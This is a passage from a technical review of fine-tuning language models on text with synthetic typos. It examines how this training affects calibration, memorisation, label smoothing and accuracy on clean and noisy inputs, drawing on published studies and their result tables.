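So far the argument has assumed unlimited data. With a limited training set, noise also acts as regularisation, a constraint that keeps a model from fitting its examples too closely. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, proved the classic result. He added small random noise with mean zero and variance *η*² to each input *x*ᵢ of a network with outputs *y*ₖ. For squared error, he showed that minimising the average error on the noisy inputs is equivalent, up to terms of order *η*², to minimising the error on clean inputs plus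 a penalty:

$$\tilde{E} = E + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_x\Bigl[\sum_k \sum_i \Bigl(\frac{\partial y_k}{\partial x_i}\Bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

The penalty is larger when the outputs change more steeply with the input. For log loss, each squared slope is divided by *y*ₖ(1 − *y*ₖ).

The proof does not apply directly to typos. A typo replaces one discrete symbol with another, and the tokenizer may then split the text differently, which can greatly change the model's input. Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, nevertheless cite Bishop as a reason to train on instructions with misspellings and other errors, but they measure only accuracy.

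By analogy, noise training should make a model's probabilities change less between a text and its misspelled copy. That helps calibration when the typos leave the meaning clear, because accuracy also changes little. Heavy noise lowers accuracy, so stable probabilities are then a poor sign of calibration.

### Memorised labels

A model that passes over the same examples many times can also lower its training loss by memorizing their labels. If every training text is different, the loss is lowest when the model gives each text's own label a probability of 1, whatever the text says. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), image classifiers learned completely random labels without a single training error, because the labels stayed the same from pass to pass. They also fitted images made of random pixels. A language model could likewise learn to be certain about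 unreadable text.

*The Calibration Generalization Gap* (Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues, 2022) measures how memorising affects calibration. The researchers found that networks are usually well calibrated on their training data, and that ECE on new data exceeds ECE on training data by no more than the difference between the two error rates. They trained one model to tell cars from trucks by showing it the same 10,000 images 100 times. Early in training, its ECE on new images was below 0.05, although it got more than 20% of them wrong. Later it became overconfident, and its ECE approached its error rate. When the researchers supplied fresh images throughout training, ECE stayed at about 0.05 or less.

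In the example above, a model that had memorised its training set would be almost certain of every answer. If its accuracy stayed the same, its ECE would be near 0.05 on clean text and 0.25 on noisy text. Generating new typos for each pass should slow memorisation, because the model never sees the same corrupted copy twice. It does not prevent memorisation, since the model can still recognise a training sentence by its undamaged words.

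Noise can also reduce memorising, which may improve calibration even on clean text. In *Bag of Tricks for In-Distribution Calibration of Pretrained Transformers*, Kim, Na and colleagues (2023) found lower ECE on clean reviews after training with random word edits, though they did not test typos.

### Noise that destroys the evidence

As corruption gets heavier, the text contains less evidence for its label. If six labels are equally common and the text is unreadable, the right confidence is one in six, but the corrupted copy keeps its original label as if that label were certain.

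Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, treat such copied labels as errors in the data. They study images that a program has altered to mislead the classifier. If an altered image supports its old label with a probability of only 0.9, copying the old labels to many such images is like mislabelling about 10% of them. In their experiments, training on a fixed set of these images led to strong overfitting, but adding random noise instead did not, even when the noise was strong enough to make test errors about as common.

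Copying labels to text with random typos does less harm than this suggests. Each label records what the writer meant, so among many damaged texts that look the same, the labels occur in the right proportions. If 75% of the originals had label A, an ideal model gives A a probability of 0.75. But a training set usually contains only one copy of a given damaged text, with one label, which the model can memorise.

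### Labels softened in proportion to damage

The natural remedy is to give damaged text a less certain label. If the developer knew that a text supported label A with a probability of 0.75, the training label could be 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B. The average loss would stay the same, and so would the ideal model, but the training signal would vary less. With ordinary labels, a model that gives A a probability of 0.75 has a loss of 0.29 on three quarters of such examples and 1.39 on the rest. With the softened label, the loss is 0.56 every time. Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2021), in *A statistical perspective on distillation*, give this lower variance as one reason why training on true class probabilities helps. *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers* (2026) extends the analysis to the step-by-step algorithm that trains neural networks.

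In practice nobody knows the true probabilities. The common substitute, label smoothing, takes a fraction *α* of the original label's certainty and spreads it evenly over all *K* labels. It has a side effect, because it also lowers the confidence of a model that had already learned the right probability. The ideal model now reports

$$(1-\alpha)\,P(y \mid x) + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

With two labels and *α* = 0.2, a text whose true probability is 0.75 gets 0.70, which is underconfident. A memorised text gets 0.90 instead of 1. Smoothing therefore reduces the overconfidence that memorising causes, but makes the model somewhat underconfident on texts it has not memorised.

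*SoftEDA* (Choi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) applied one fixed *α* to texts with randomly inserted, deleted, swapped or replaced words. Accuracy rose on most of seven classification tasks, but the headline results use the best of five values of *α* for each task, which overstates the gains. For BERT, the best value was 0.1 on one task and 0.3 on another. The paper did not measure calibration and left character noise to future work. A follow-up, *AutoAugment Is What You Need* (Choi, Jin and colleagues, 2024), acknowledges that the right value is hard to find for each model and dataset.

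A fixed value also treats one typo like twenty. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Soft Augmentation for Image Classification*, instead tie the label to how much of a cropped image remains visible:

$$p = 1 - (1-p_{\min})(1-v)^k$$

Here *p* is the probability for the original label, *v* is the visible share, *p*ₘᵢₙ is the chance level, and *k* = 2 worked well. Combined with other image changes, the method cut ECE by more than half. If *v* stood for the share of undamaged words, the original label of a text with six possible labels and 30% of its words damaged would get a probability of 0.93. BERT without noise training got only 52% of tweets right at about that noise rate, so developers can't reuse the image curve unchanged. The share of damaged words is also a crude guide, because one changed "not" can matter more than ten other typos.

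AutoLabel, the method Qin, Wang and colleagues (2023) present in *What Are Effective Labels for Augmented Data?*, avoids having to choose a curve. It corrupts held-out images at each level of damage and measures the model's calibration after every pass. If the model is overconfident at some level, AutoLabel lowers the label's probability for that level in proportion to the ECE. If the model is underconfident, AutoLabel raises that probability. This could also correct the side effect of smoothing. The table shows results on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, for classifiers trained on images altered to mislead them and tested on other kinds of corruption.

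| Training | Clean accuracy | ECE, clean | ECE, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No altered images | 79.5% | 0.061 | 0.176 |
| Altered images, original labels | 71.5% | 0.080 | 0.135 |
| Altered images, fixed smoothing | 71.7% | 0.044 | 0.067 |
| Altered images, AutoLabel | 75.8% | 0.037 | 0.062 |

Training on the altered images with their original labels improved calibration on corrupted images but worsened it on clean ones, and noise training on text might have a similar effect. Softened labels prevented the worse calibration on clean images, but not the loss of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from softening the labels at all, and adjusting them to the damage added little here. The adjustment added more with AugMix, which blends several mild image changes. With AugMix, ECE on corrupted images was 0.109 with the original labels, 0.065 with fixed smoothing and 0.042 with AutoLabel.

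Too much softening can also reduce accuracy. In *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing*, Siedel, Gupta and colleagues (2025) found that softening raised accuracy when they used one kind of image change, but that the gain vanished as they combined more kinds. On one dataset, softening all the way down to chance reduced accuracy on corrupted images from 31.0% to 26.4%. They did not measure calibration. Typo generators also combine several operations, though swaps and deletions may be more alike than rotations and colour changes.

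### Noise stronger than in training

Calibration always refers to a particular distribution of inputs, and *Confidence Calibration for Domain Generalization under Covariate Shift* (2021) notes that it is usually lost when the distribution changes. This happens because texts that never occur in training add nothing to the mixture loss, so two models with the same loss can assign them entirely different confidences.

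Training at one noise rate covers some variation in how many words are damaged. If a program damages each word of a ten-word message with probability 0.2, about 11% of messages stay intact and 12% have four or more damaged words. But fewer than 1% have six or more, so the model learns almost nothing about messages in which most words are wrong. If it has learned to report 0.75 confidence whenever it sees damage, and heavier noise lowers its accuracy to 0.55, it is overconfident by 0.20. A model that had learned how accuracy falls with each additional typo might do better, but the loss doesn't ensure that it extends that trend correctly.

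### Predictions

The theory leads to several predictions that experiments can check:

- On a test set with the same mix of clean and noisy text as the training data, average confidence should be close to accuracy. Measured separately, clean text should tend towards underconfidence and noisy text towards overconfidence. The split should be wider for errors that form valid words than for visible misspellings.
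- Repeated passes over one fixed set of corrupted copies should raise overconfidence, most of all on heavily damaged text. New typos for each pass should slow the rise.
- Above the highest noise rate in training, confidence should usually fall more slowly than accuracy.
- Softened labels should help most when the training set is small and the noise heavy. With plenty of data and light noise, fixed smoothing should make the model underconfident.
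- Noise training may lower ECE without changing confidence at all. If accuracy on noisy text rises from 0.60 to 0.75 and average confidence stays at 0.85, the gap shrinks from 0.25 to 0.10. A study has to report average confidence as well as ECE to show whether the model has learned to doubt damaged text or only to read it better.

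## Fine-tuning on corrupted text and its effect on accuracy

Most experiments on noise training measure its effect on accuracy, not on calibration.

### The recipe

A developer who already has labelled examples needs no new ones. The steps are:

1. Choose the typo generators. They should imitate the errors expected in use, such as keyboard slips for chat messages and confusions between similar letters for scanned pages.
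2. Decide how many examples to corrupt, and how heavily. If half of the examples have typos in 10% of their words, 5% of all words in the training set contain a typo. Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks*, tried shares from 10% to 100% and found the best balance between clean and noisy performance at 50% to 70%.
3. Corrupt only the input and keep the original label or answer. A model that writes text would otherwise learn to produce typos. Bayer, Kaufhold and Reuter (2021), in *A Survey on Data Augmentation for Text Classification*, use the term "safety" for the probability that an edit leaves the label correct. Reading a sample of the corrupted examples gives a rough estimate of it.
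4. Generate new typos for each pass through the data, to slow memorisation. Liu and colleagues instead prepared their corrupted datasets in advance and trained most models on them for two passes. Alajrami and colleagues made only one pass, so no copy came up twice.
5. Keep the learning rate low. This number sets how much each training step changes the model.
6. Train a second model in the same way on clean text only, and compare the two on both clean and noisy validation text. A sensible rule is to pick the version with the highest noisy accuracy among those that lose no more than a fixed amount on clean text. Brom's limit is 2 points.

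Tao and colleagues trained the last four layers of finished models on pairs of clean and corrupted text with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. The models' outputs became less sensitive to noise, but their accuracy on tasks fell to almost zero. Measuring only sensitivity to noise would have missed this failure. With a learning rate ten times lower, the models kept their accuracy on clean text, and the gain on a sentiment task was 5 to 8 points. The safe learning rate depends on the setup, since Alajrami and colleagues also used 10⁻⁵ and saw no collapse.

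The four recent studies follow this recipe loosely, and only part of their noise consists of typos.

| Study | Models | Training examples corrupted | Kinds of noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alajrami and colleagues | Qwen and Llama, 7 to 72 billion parameters | 25% to 100% | Misspellings and five kinds of word edits |
| Liu and colleagues | Code models, 1 to 7 billion parameters | 10% to 100% | Typos, changed capitals, synonyms, rephrased sentences |
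| Tao and colleagues | Qwen, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters | A fraction | Random character substitution |
| Brom | Laya, 0.3 billion parameters | 50% | Typos, swapped words, missing accents and punctuation |

### From translation to deliberate attacks

In 2017, Belinkov and Bisk trained machine translation models on text with added synthetic and natural errors. Bayer and colleagues describe a more targeted version by Ebrahimi and colleagues, who searched for letter changes that raised a trained classifier's loss. A new classifier trained on both the original and the altered texts had a lower error rate.

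By 2020, noise training had become a baseline for testing other defences, and it did badly against deliberate attacks. In *Robust Encodings*, Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020) let an attacker make one edit to every word of a text and search for a combination that changed the model's answer. On average across six language tasks, BERT got 12.2% of the attacked texts right with standard noise training and 35.3% with a program that corrects typos. The researchers' own method replaces words with codes before BERT reads them, and words that typos could turn into one another share a code. It reached 71.3%, counting a text as correct only if BERT answered correctly for every allowed combination of typos.

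The baseline's 12.2% is worse than guessing, which is possible because the attacker chooses the typos after seeing how the model responds. An attacker who replaces one letter in each of ten five-letter words can choose from about 10²¹ versions of the text, and training covers very few of them.

Random typos do much less harm than typos chosen by an attacker, because people who mistype do not search for the worst combination. Brom tested both on Laya, an open typed decision model, after fine-tuning it on clean Portuguese commands to a voice assistant. Random typos in 10% of words lowered its accuracy from 97.3% to 94.4%. A search for the most damaging typo changed 27.5% of its decisions with a single edit. Handling random typos well is therefore no evidence that a model can withstand an attacker.

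### Clean fine-tuning as the comparison

Fine-tuning on clean text can itself raise accuracy on noisy text, so comparing a noise-trained model with the original can overstate how much the typos improved accuracy.

Liu and colleagues found a large difference when they fine-tuned five open code models, one of them at two levels of numerical precision, on about 30,000 programming requests. They tested the models on 161 Python problems, with and without changes to the problem descriptions. The training data for the noise-trained models contained only corrupted requests, with all the kinds of noise mixed. The figures are averages over the six model versions.

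| Training | Solved, clean descriptions | Solved, corrupted descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.1% | 6.2% |
| Clean requests | 30.9% | 26.3% |
| Corrupted requests | 29.9% | 26.8% |

Fine-tuning on corrupted text raised accuracy on corrupted problems by 20.6 percentage points over the original models, but fine-tuning on clean text alone raised it by 20.1. The original models had mainly learned to continue existing code, so either kind of fine-tuning probably taught them to follow a written request. Compared with clean fine-tuning, training on corrupted text raised accuracy by half a point on corrupted problems and lowered it by one point on clean ones.

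The effect also varied between models, which the average does not show. On corrupted problems, noise training raised accuracy over clean training by 3.9 points for CodeLlama-7B at full precision and by 1.7 points at half precision. It lowered accuracy by 2.8 points for DeepSeek-Coder, the best model. Accuracy for the other three changed by less than half a point.

Liu and colleagues themselves report a clearer benefit, because they judge robustness by relative degradation, the share of its clean score that a model loses on noisy text:

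$$\text{relative degradation} = \frac{\text{clean score} - \text{noisy score}}{\text{clean score}}$$

Relative degradation, the percentage by which a model's score falls from clean to corrupted problems, can improve even when the model gets worse. StarCoderBase-1B scored 21.3% on clean problems and 17.9% on corrupted ones after clean training, but 20.2% and 17.7% after noise training. Noise training still reduced its relative degradation from 16.0% to 12.4%, because the clean score dropped more than the corrupted one. The model trained on clean requests would have served users slightly better, whatever share of their requests contained errors.

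Ordinary fine-tuning also made Brom's classifier more accurate on corrupted text. On Portuguese commands with typos in 10% of words, some words swapped, and accents and punctuation removed, the original Laya got 64.6% right. After fine-tuning on clean commands, it got 93.9% right.

Fine-tuning on clean instructions can also reduce a model's accuracy on corrupted ones, and including corrupted instructions in the training set can prevent this loss. Alajrami and colleagues tested Qwen-7B on Big-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of 23 difficult reasoning tasks, with every instruction corrupted. The original model scored 54.9%. Fine-tuning on clean instructions lowered the score to 50.6%, while fine-tuning on a half-corrupted set left it almost unchanged at 54.8%.

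### What the noise adds

Brom's measurement of the added benefit is the most careful. He trained Laya with and without noise, three times each, and compared the versions on the same commands. He chose the main noisy test, the same mixture with typos in 10% of words, before running the experiment.

| Language | Change on clean text (95% interval) | Change on noisy text (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
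| Portuguese | +0.3 points (−0.1 to 0.8) | +1.6 points (0.7 to 2.4) |
| English | +0.3 points (−0.2 to 0.8) | +0.8 points (0.1 to 1.5) |

In Portuguese, noise lowered the accuracy of the model trained on clean text from 96.4% to 93.0%. Noise training raised accuracy on noisy commands to 94.6%, recovering about half of the loss. Brom calls accuracy on clean text after noise training "non-inferior", which means that the interval rules out a loss of 2 points or more. Here the intervals rule out even a loss of half a point. The English gain is less certain because its interval barely excludes zero, and Brom labels the analysis exploratory and does not correct for the paper's many comparisons.

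For larger models trained to follow general instructions, the benefit is harder to find. Alajrami and colleagues fine-tuned four models on 122,806 instructions, varying the share that was corrupted. They tested the models on BBH, MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects) and GSM8K. The table compares models trained with half the instructions corrupted to models trained on clean ones. Each cell gives the change in points on clean test instructions, then the change when every test instruction is corrupted.

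| Model | MMLU | BBH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | +0.1 / +0.2 | +0.2 / +4.2 | 0.0 / −0.1 |
| Llama-8B | +0.1 / +0.3 | −0.3 / +0.2 | −0.2 / −0.3 |
| Qwen-72B | −0.1 / +0.2 | −0.5 / −0.2 | −0.1 / +0.5 |
| Llama-70B | −0.1 / +0.2 | −0.6 / +0.5 | −2.1 / +0.1 |

Apart from Qwen-7B's BBH score, no score on corrupted instructions changed by more than half a point. Corrupting all the training instructions helped Llama-70B more on MMLU, raising its score by 1.4 points on corrupted questions and 0.5 on clean ones.

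The study is weak evidence about typos in particular. Misspelling was one of six equally common edits, and the others deleted, shuffled, replaced or inserted words. So when half of the instructions were corrupted, only about one in twelve contained typos, and those instructions had typos in a quarter of their words. The researchers tested shuffling and the removal of common words such as "the" separately, but not misspelling.

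The instruction may also matter less than expected. Llama-8B scored 60.9% on clean BBH tasks after training on clean instructions and 62.3% after training on instructions whose words were completely shuffled. Alajrami and colleagues suggest that a model can often infer the task from the uncorrupted input that follows the instruction. If so, corrupting the instruction removes little that the model needs, and there is little lost accuracy for training on such noise to recover.

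Tao and colleagues corrupted the text more heavily and found larger gains, but also some losses. They fine-tuned two Qwen models on clean and noisy text, then tested them on AG News and on SST-2, where the task is to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The noise replaced characters at random, and each rate is the share of characters replaced. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with fine-tuning on clean text.

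| Model and task | Clean | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, SST-2 | 0 | +1 | +5 | +2 | +6 | +19 |
| 1.5B, AG News | +1 | −3 | +2 | +6 | +5 | +13 |
| 1.5B, SST-2 | −3 | −2 | −2 | −5 | −3 | +5 |
| 7B, AG News | −4 | −5 | −3 | −6 | −5 | +5 |
| Average | −1.5 | −2.3 | +0.5 | −0.8 | +0.8 | +10.5 |

The paper's claim that clean accuracy stays within a point of the baseline is true only of the top two rows, which are the results it highlights. In the other two rows, noise training lowered accuracy at every noise rate up to 20% and raised it only at 30%.

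Accuracy differences of a point or two mean little here. For example, the 1.5B model trained on clean text scored 79% on SST-2 at a noise rate of 10% and 81% at 15%, although more noise should not make the task easier. The 7B model's accuracy losses on AG News are harder to dismiss, because they are between 3 and 6 points at all five noise rates from 0% to 20%.

Few people make as many typos as in the right-hand column, where 30% of characters are wrong and 83% of five-letter words contain an error. When 5% of characters are wrong, 23% of five-letter words contain an error, and noise training lowered accuracy in three of the four rows.

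### Why heavy noise leaves more to gain

Fine-tuning on corrupted text can recover little accuracy when the noise is light, because little has been lost. On SST-2, the 7B model trained on clean text lost 3 points when 5% of characters were wrong and 36 points when 30% were wrong. At 30%, its accuracy was 55%, close to guessing between two labels, while the noise-trained version reached 74%.

| Characters replaced | Lost after clean training | Recovered by noise training |
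|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 points | 1 point |
| 10% | 8 points | 5 points |
| 15% | 14 points | 2 points |
| 20% | 20 points | 6 points |
| 30% | 36 points | 19 points |

Fine-tuning recovered 63% of the lost accuracy at a noise rate of 10%, 30% at 20% and 53% at 30%, so the recovered share does not rise steadily with the noise. Brom's classifier recovered 47% under much lighter noise. The largest gains therefore occur mainly because the noise had removed more accuracy, not because the training works better on badly damaged text.

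Models may also have learned to cope with light noise before fine-tuning. Bayer and colleagues cite work by Longpre and colleagues, who found that many ways of altering training text do not help large pretrained models. They suggest that alterations help only when they create language patterns the model has not seen before. Web text contains many common misspellings, so a large model is probably familiar with "retrun", though it is not familiar with sentences in which a third of the characters are random.

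The accuracy gain cannot keep growing with the noise, because both models do no better than chance once the text is unreadable. It should therefore peak at some intermediate noise rate, which Tao and colleagues do not appear to have reached in their tests on SST-2.

### Matching the noise in training and use

A model trained on one kind of corrupted text does not necessarily learn to handle another. To handle typos, it has to learn to recognize a word from the different tokens its misspelling produces, whereas to handle missing words, it has to infer them from the context.

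Tao and colleagues tested training on misspelled text with embedding models, which turn a sentence into a list of numbers so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. They trained two BERT models to give matching sentences similar lists. For one model, they replaced half of the matching pairs with pairs made of a clean sentence and its misspelled copy. The test compared the models' similarity scores with human ratings. With 10% of characters wrong, the ordinary model kept 52% of its score on clean text, and the noise-trained model kept 59%. The training helped only against character noise. A third model, trained on a mixture of character, keyboard and word noise, resisted character noise just as well and remained robust to missing words.

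Results for code models fit this pattern less closely. Liu and colleagues trained StarCoderBase-1B separately on character, word and sentence changes, and then on all three together. The table shows the share of Python problems each version solved.

| Training data | Clean | Character changes | Word changes | Sentence changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 21.3% | 14.3% | 18.4% | 18.9% |
| Character changes | 17.9% | 15.6% | 15.2% | 16.6% |
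| Word changes | 17.1% | 14.5% | 16.5% | 16.8% |
| Sentence changes | 20.7% | 15.2% | 17.6% | 20.0% |
| All three | 20.2% | 16.6% | 18.5% | 19.2% |

Training on character changes raised the score on character changes by 1.3 points but lowered it on the other two kinds of noise by 2 to 3 points. Training on the mixture raised the score on character changes more, by 2.3 points. Training on word changes made the model worse at handling word changes than training on clean text did.

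When the researchers split character noise into three kinds, the same model gained only on the most harmful one.

| Noise in training and test | Lost after clean training | Change from noise training |
|---|---|---|
| Changed capitals | 6.5 points | +1.5 points |
| Random typos | 3.8 points | −0.7 points |
| Swapped letters | 2.6 points | −1.9 points |

These differences are one to three problems out of 161, in a single small model, so the exact order could be chance. Still, they suggest that matching the training typos to the noise is not enough to improve accuracy when the noise does little harm. The training then has little accuracy to recover on noisy text and can still lower the model's general performance.

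Both studies support using a mixture of generators when a developer cannot predict which errors users will make. Brom's gains also come from a mixture, but he used the same operations in training and testing, so his figures show how much noise training can help when the developer has guessed the type of noise correctly.

### When clean accuracy falls

Models fine-tuned on corrupted text lose between zero and about 4 points of accuracy on clean text. Brom found no loss. Alajrami and colleagues found changes of at most 0.6 points in eleven of their twelve comparisons, but Llama-70B lost 2.1 points on GSM8K. In Liu and colleagues' tests, five of the six code models lost between 0.4 and 2.4 points. Tao and colleagues report a small loss for their embedding model, and their Qwen models lost 3 points on SST-2 in one case and 4 on AG News in another.

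Model size does not explain these differences. In Tao and colleagues' experiments, the 1.5B model lost accuracy on SST-2 but not on AG News, while the 7B model lost accuracy on AG News but not on SST-2. Among the code models, CodeLlama-7B at full precision lost more than either of the much smaller StarCoder models.

The amount of clean text left in training is a more plausible factor. Brom kept half of the examples clean. Alajrami and colleagues corrupted only the instructions, so even the models with 100% corrupted instructions were trained on clean inputs and answers. The code models in the tables above were trained only on corrupted requests. When Liu and colleagues varied the share of corrupted examples, performance on clean problems dropped most at 90% and above. However, performance did not change smoothly with the share, and it depended partly on which examples they happened to corrupt.

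Fine-tuning on one kind of noise seems to reduce accuracy on clean text more than fine-tuning on varied noise. StarCoderBase-1B lost 3.4 points on clean problems after training on character changes alone, but 1.1 after training on the full mixture. A model that sees the same kind of damage in every example may adapt to it and get worse at handling ordinary text.

Small training sets may add to the problem. With 60% of the examples corrupted, cutting the dataset to a half or a quarter of its size lowered the code models' clean performance by 15% to 25% on average. Part of that loss probably comes from having less data rather than from the noise, since the models would also have learned less from fewer clean examples.

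Whether a clean cost is acceptable depends on how much of the incoming text is noisy. If noise training gains *g* points on noisy text and loses *c* points on clean text, and a share *s* of the traffic is noisy, overall accuracy changes by

$$\Delta = s\,g - (1-s)\,c$$

Noise training raises overall accuracy when *s*, the share of requests that contain errors, is greater than *c*/(*g* + *c*). The average code model gains 0.5 points on noisy requests and loses 1.0 on clean ones, so more than two thirds of requests must contain errors for the training to help. For StarCoderBase-1B trained on the full mixture and tested on character changes, the threshold is about one third. Brom's classifier has no measurable loss on clean text, so the training helps with any share of noisy requests.

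The accuracy gain from noise training should be measured at the noise rate that users actually produce. On AG News, the trained 7B Qwen model gained 5 points when 30% of characters were wrong and lost 4 on clean text. Those results suggest that training improves overall accuracy once more than 44% of messages are noisy. When only 10% of characters were wrong, however, the model lost accuracy on the noisy text too, so at that rate training would lower overall accuracy for any mix of clean and noisy messages.

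## Whether noise training repairs confidence

Nobody seems to have tested directly whether fine-tuning on typos keeps confidence in line with accuracy on misspelled text. A literature search found no study that reports ECE, Brier score or log loss on such text both with and without noise training. The closest experiments measure only accuracy, edit whole words instead of characters, or use images. They suggest that training on altered inputs can reduce overconfidence but sometimes makes models underconfident on clean inputs.

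Brom had the pair of models needed to test whether noise training repairs confidence, one trained with character noise and one without, but he compared only their accuracy. If average confidence stayed the same, the accuracy gains on noisy commands would reduce overconfidence by 1.6 points in Portuguese and 0.8 in English. He also chose confidence thresholds that gave the model trained without noise 95% accuracy on clean commands. On noisy commands, practically all of these thresholds failed to maintain that accuracy in Portuguese, and 97% failed in English. The noise-trained model got 94.6% of the noisy Portuguese commands right, so whether it could keep a 95% guarantee depends on whether it is less confident when it is wrong.

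### Random word edits

In 2023, Kim and colleagues ran the text experiment closest to this question. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, to judge film reviews (SST-2), sort questions into six types (TREC) and sort news articles into 20 topics (20 Newsgroups). For some versions, a program edited the training texts, either by replacing words with synonyms and deleting, swapping or inserting words, or by inserting only punctuation marks. The test texts were clean. The table gives ECE in percent, averaged over five runs.

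| Training texts | SST-2 | TREC | 20 Newsgroups |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data, unedited | 4.13 | 2.41 | 9.51 |
| All data, random word edits | 2.95 | 1.87 | 8.69 |
| All data, inserted punctuation | 3.70 | 2.35 | 9.85 |
| 10% of data, unedited | 7.42 | 4.08 | 11.37 |
| 10% of data, random word edits | 5.01 | 2.83 | 10.52 |
| 10% of data, inserted punctuation | 6.69 | 4.68 | 11.49 |

Word edits lowered ECE in all six comparisons. Inserting punctuation helped less and raised ECE in three of them. With all the data, word edits lowered accuracy by at most 0.3 points and improved log loss on every task, for example from 0.264 to 0.193 on SST-2. The TREC result is the least certain because its test set has only about 500 questions.

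The edits seem to have made RoBERTa less confident, since its accuracy did not rise. If it was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence on SST-2 fell from 98.5% to 97.2%. ECE also fell more with less training data, at least on SST-2 and TREC, as one would expect if the edits made the examples harder to memorise.

Kim and colleagues got at least as much improvement from unedited text by minimising the Brier score instead of log loss. ECE on SST-2 was 2.95%, the same as with word edits, and it was lower than with word edits on the other two tasks.

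These results show that altering training text need not harm calibration on clean text, but they provide little evidence about typos. A drop of about one point in confidence would hardly matter next to the gaps of 10 to 29 points that typos caused in BERT. Confidence might fall further on damaged text, but this experiment did not test that.

### Stable outputs and calibrated outputs

Tao and colleagues did use character noise, and they measured how much it changed a model's output probabilities. They continued training nine language models on text with character noise, updating only the upper layers. They then compared each model's probabilities for the next token after a clean text and after its corrupted copy, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

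$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q) = H\!\left(\frac{p+q}{2}\right) - \frac{H(p)+H(q)}{2}$$

Here *p* and *q* are the two sets of probabilities and *H* is entropy, which is higher when the probabilities are more spread out. The divergence is zero if noise doesn't change the probabilities, and its maximum is 0.69. With 10% of characters replaced, training on typos lowered the average divergence from 0.30 to 0.17. Training six of the models on word noise instead also lowered it to 0.17, so the effect did not require training on typos.

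A lower divergence means more stable outputs, but the formula does not include the right answer, so it cannot show whether confidence matches accuracy. Suppose a model chooses between two labels for each of 100 clean texts, is 95% confident each time, and gets 95 right. The table shows three ways it could respond to noise.

| Response to noise | Accuracy | Confidence | Calibration | Average divergence |
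|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten right answers become wrong, confidence stays the same | 85% | 95% | Overconfident by 10 points | 0.049 |
| Answers stay the same, confidence falls | 95% | 85% | Underconfident by 10 points | 0.014 |
| Ten right answers become wrong, confidence falls | 85% | 85% | Calibrated | 0.051 |

The only calibrated response has the highest divergence from the model's predictions on clean text, because the model has to change its probabilities to reflect its lower accuracy on noisy text. Training that minimised divergence would favour the underconfident response. Only a divergence of zero guarantees that the model is as well calibrated as on clean text, because it then gives the same answers with the same confidence.

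*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes a text classifier whose confidence was stable but poorly calibrated. After training meant to protect it from attacks, its average confidence was 99.97% on clean text and 99.91% on text in which an attacker had replaced words. An ordinary classifier's confidence fell from 97.1% to 86.0%. The stable classifier was still no better calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 52.4% compared with 48.8% for the ordinary one.

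### Evidence from image classification

Researchers have tested the same idea much more thoroughly on images. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) trained classifiers on altered photographs and measured their calibration on both clean and corrupted ones. The AugMix method applies random chains of operations such as rotation, blends the results and mixes in the original. Training included none of the 15 kinds of corruption used in the test, such as blur, snow and fog.

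The table compares AugMix with other methods, using averages over four networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Mixup blends two images and their labels in the same proportions, so a picture that is 70% cat and 30% dog gets a label with those probabilities. Adversarial training uses images altered to mislead the classifier. Calibration error here is the root mean square of the gaps between confidence and accuracy, which gives large gaps more weight than ECE does.

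| Training | Wrong answers, clean | Wrong answers, corrupted | Calibration error, clean | Calibration error, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.4% | 29.0% | 5.7% | 23.0% |
| AugMix | 5.1% | 12.5% | 3.6% | 8.5% |
| Mixup | 5.2% | 23.5% | 13.9% | 11.4% |
| Adversarial training | 17.3% | 27.2% | 11.0% | 11.9% |

All three methods cut calibration error on corrupted images by about half or more, but probably for different reasons. AugMix raised accuracy on these images by 16.5 points and lowered calibration error by 14.5, so the improvement in calibration could have come entirely from higher accuracy. Adversarial training raised accuracy by only 1.8 points but lowered calibration error by 11.1, so if the networks were overconfident throughout, most of the improvement must have come from lower confidence. Mixup falls between these two cases.

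Mixup and adversarial training made image classifiers underconfident on clean images, roughly doubling their calibration error. *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration* (Wen, Jerfel and colleagues, 2020) reports this for Mixup. *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (2021) reports it for an adversarially trained classifier, although that classifier was less overconfident than an ordinary one under attack. If a system sends inputs below a fixed confidence threshold to people for review, an underconfident model would make them review more clean inputs than necessary.

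AugMix may also help a model's confidence fall when its accuracy does. Hendrycks and colleagues combined it with an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several networks, and tested the combination on increasingly corrupted photographs from ImageNet, a much larger dataset. As the corruption worsened, the error rate rose but calibration error stayed nearly constant. The ensemble could account for part of this result.

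Wen and colleagues added Mixup to ensembles already trained with AugMix. On CIFAR-100, this lowered ECE on corrupted images from 7.1% to 4.8% but raised it on clean images from 2.96% to 4.19%. On CIFAR-10, ECE rose slightly on both clean and corrupted images. They then checked the model's confidence on each class after every training epoch and used Mixup only for classes on which it was overconfident. On CIFAR-100, this reduced ECE to 2.35% on clean images and 4.4% on corrupted ones. At least for images, then, training can improve calibration on corrupted inputs without worsening it on clean ones.

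*Navigating Noise* (Ferianc, Bohdal and colleagues, 2023) compared a wider range of methods, including random changes to a network's internal activations and weights. AugMix again did well on CIFAR-10, cutting ECE on corrupted images by about two thirds. Across the image datasets, however, most methods improved accuracy on corrupted images without generally lowering ECE, and some raised it by a few points.

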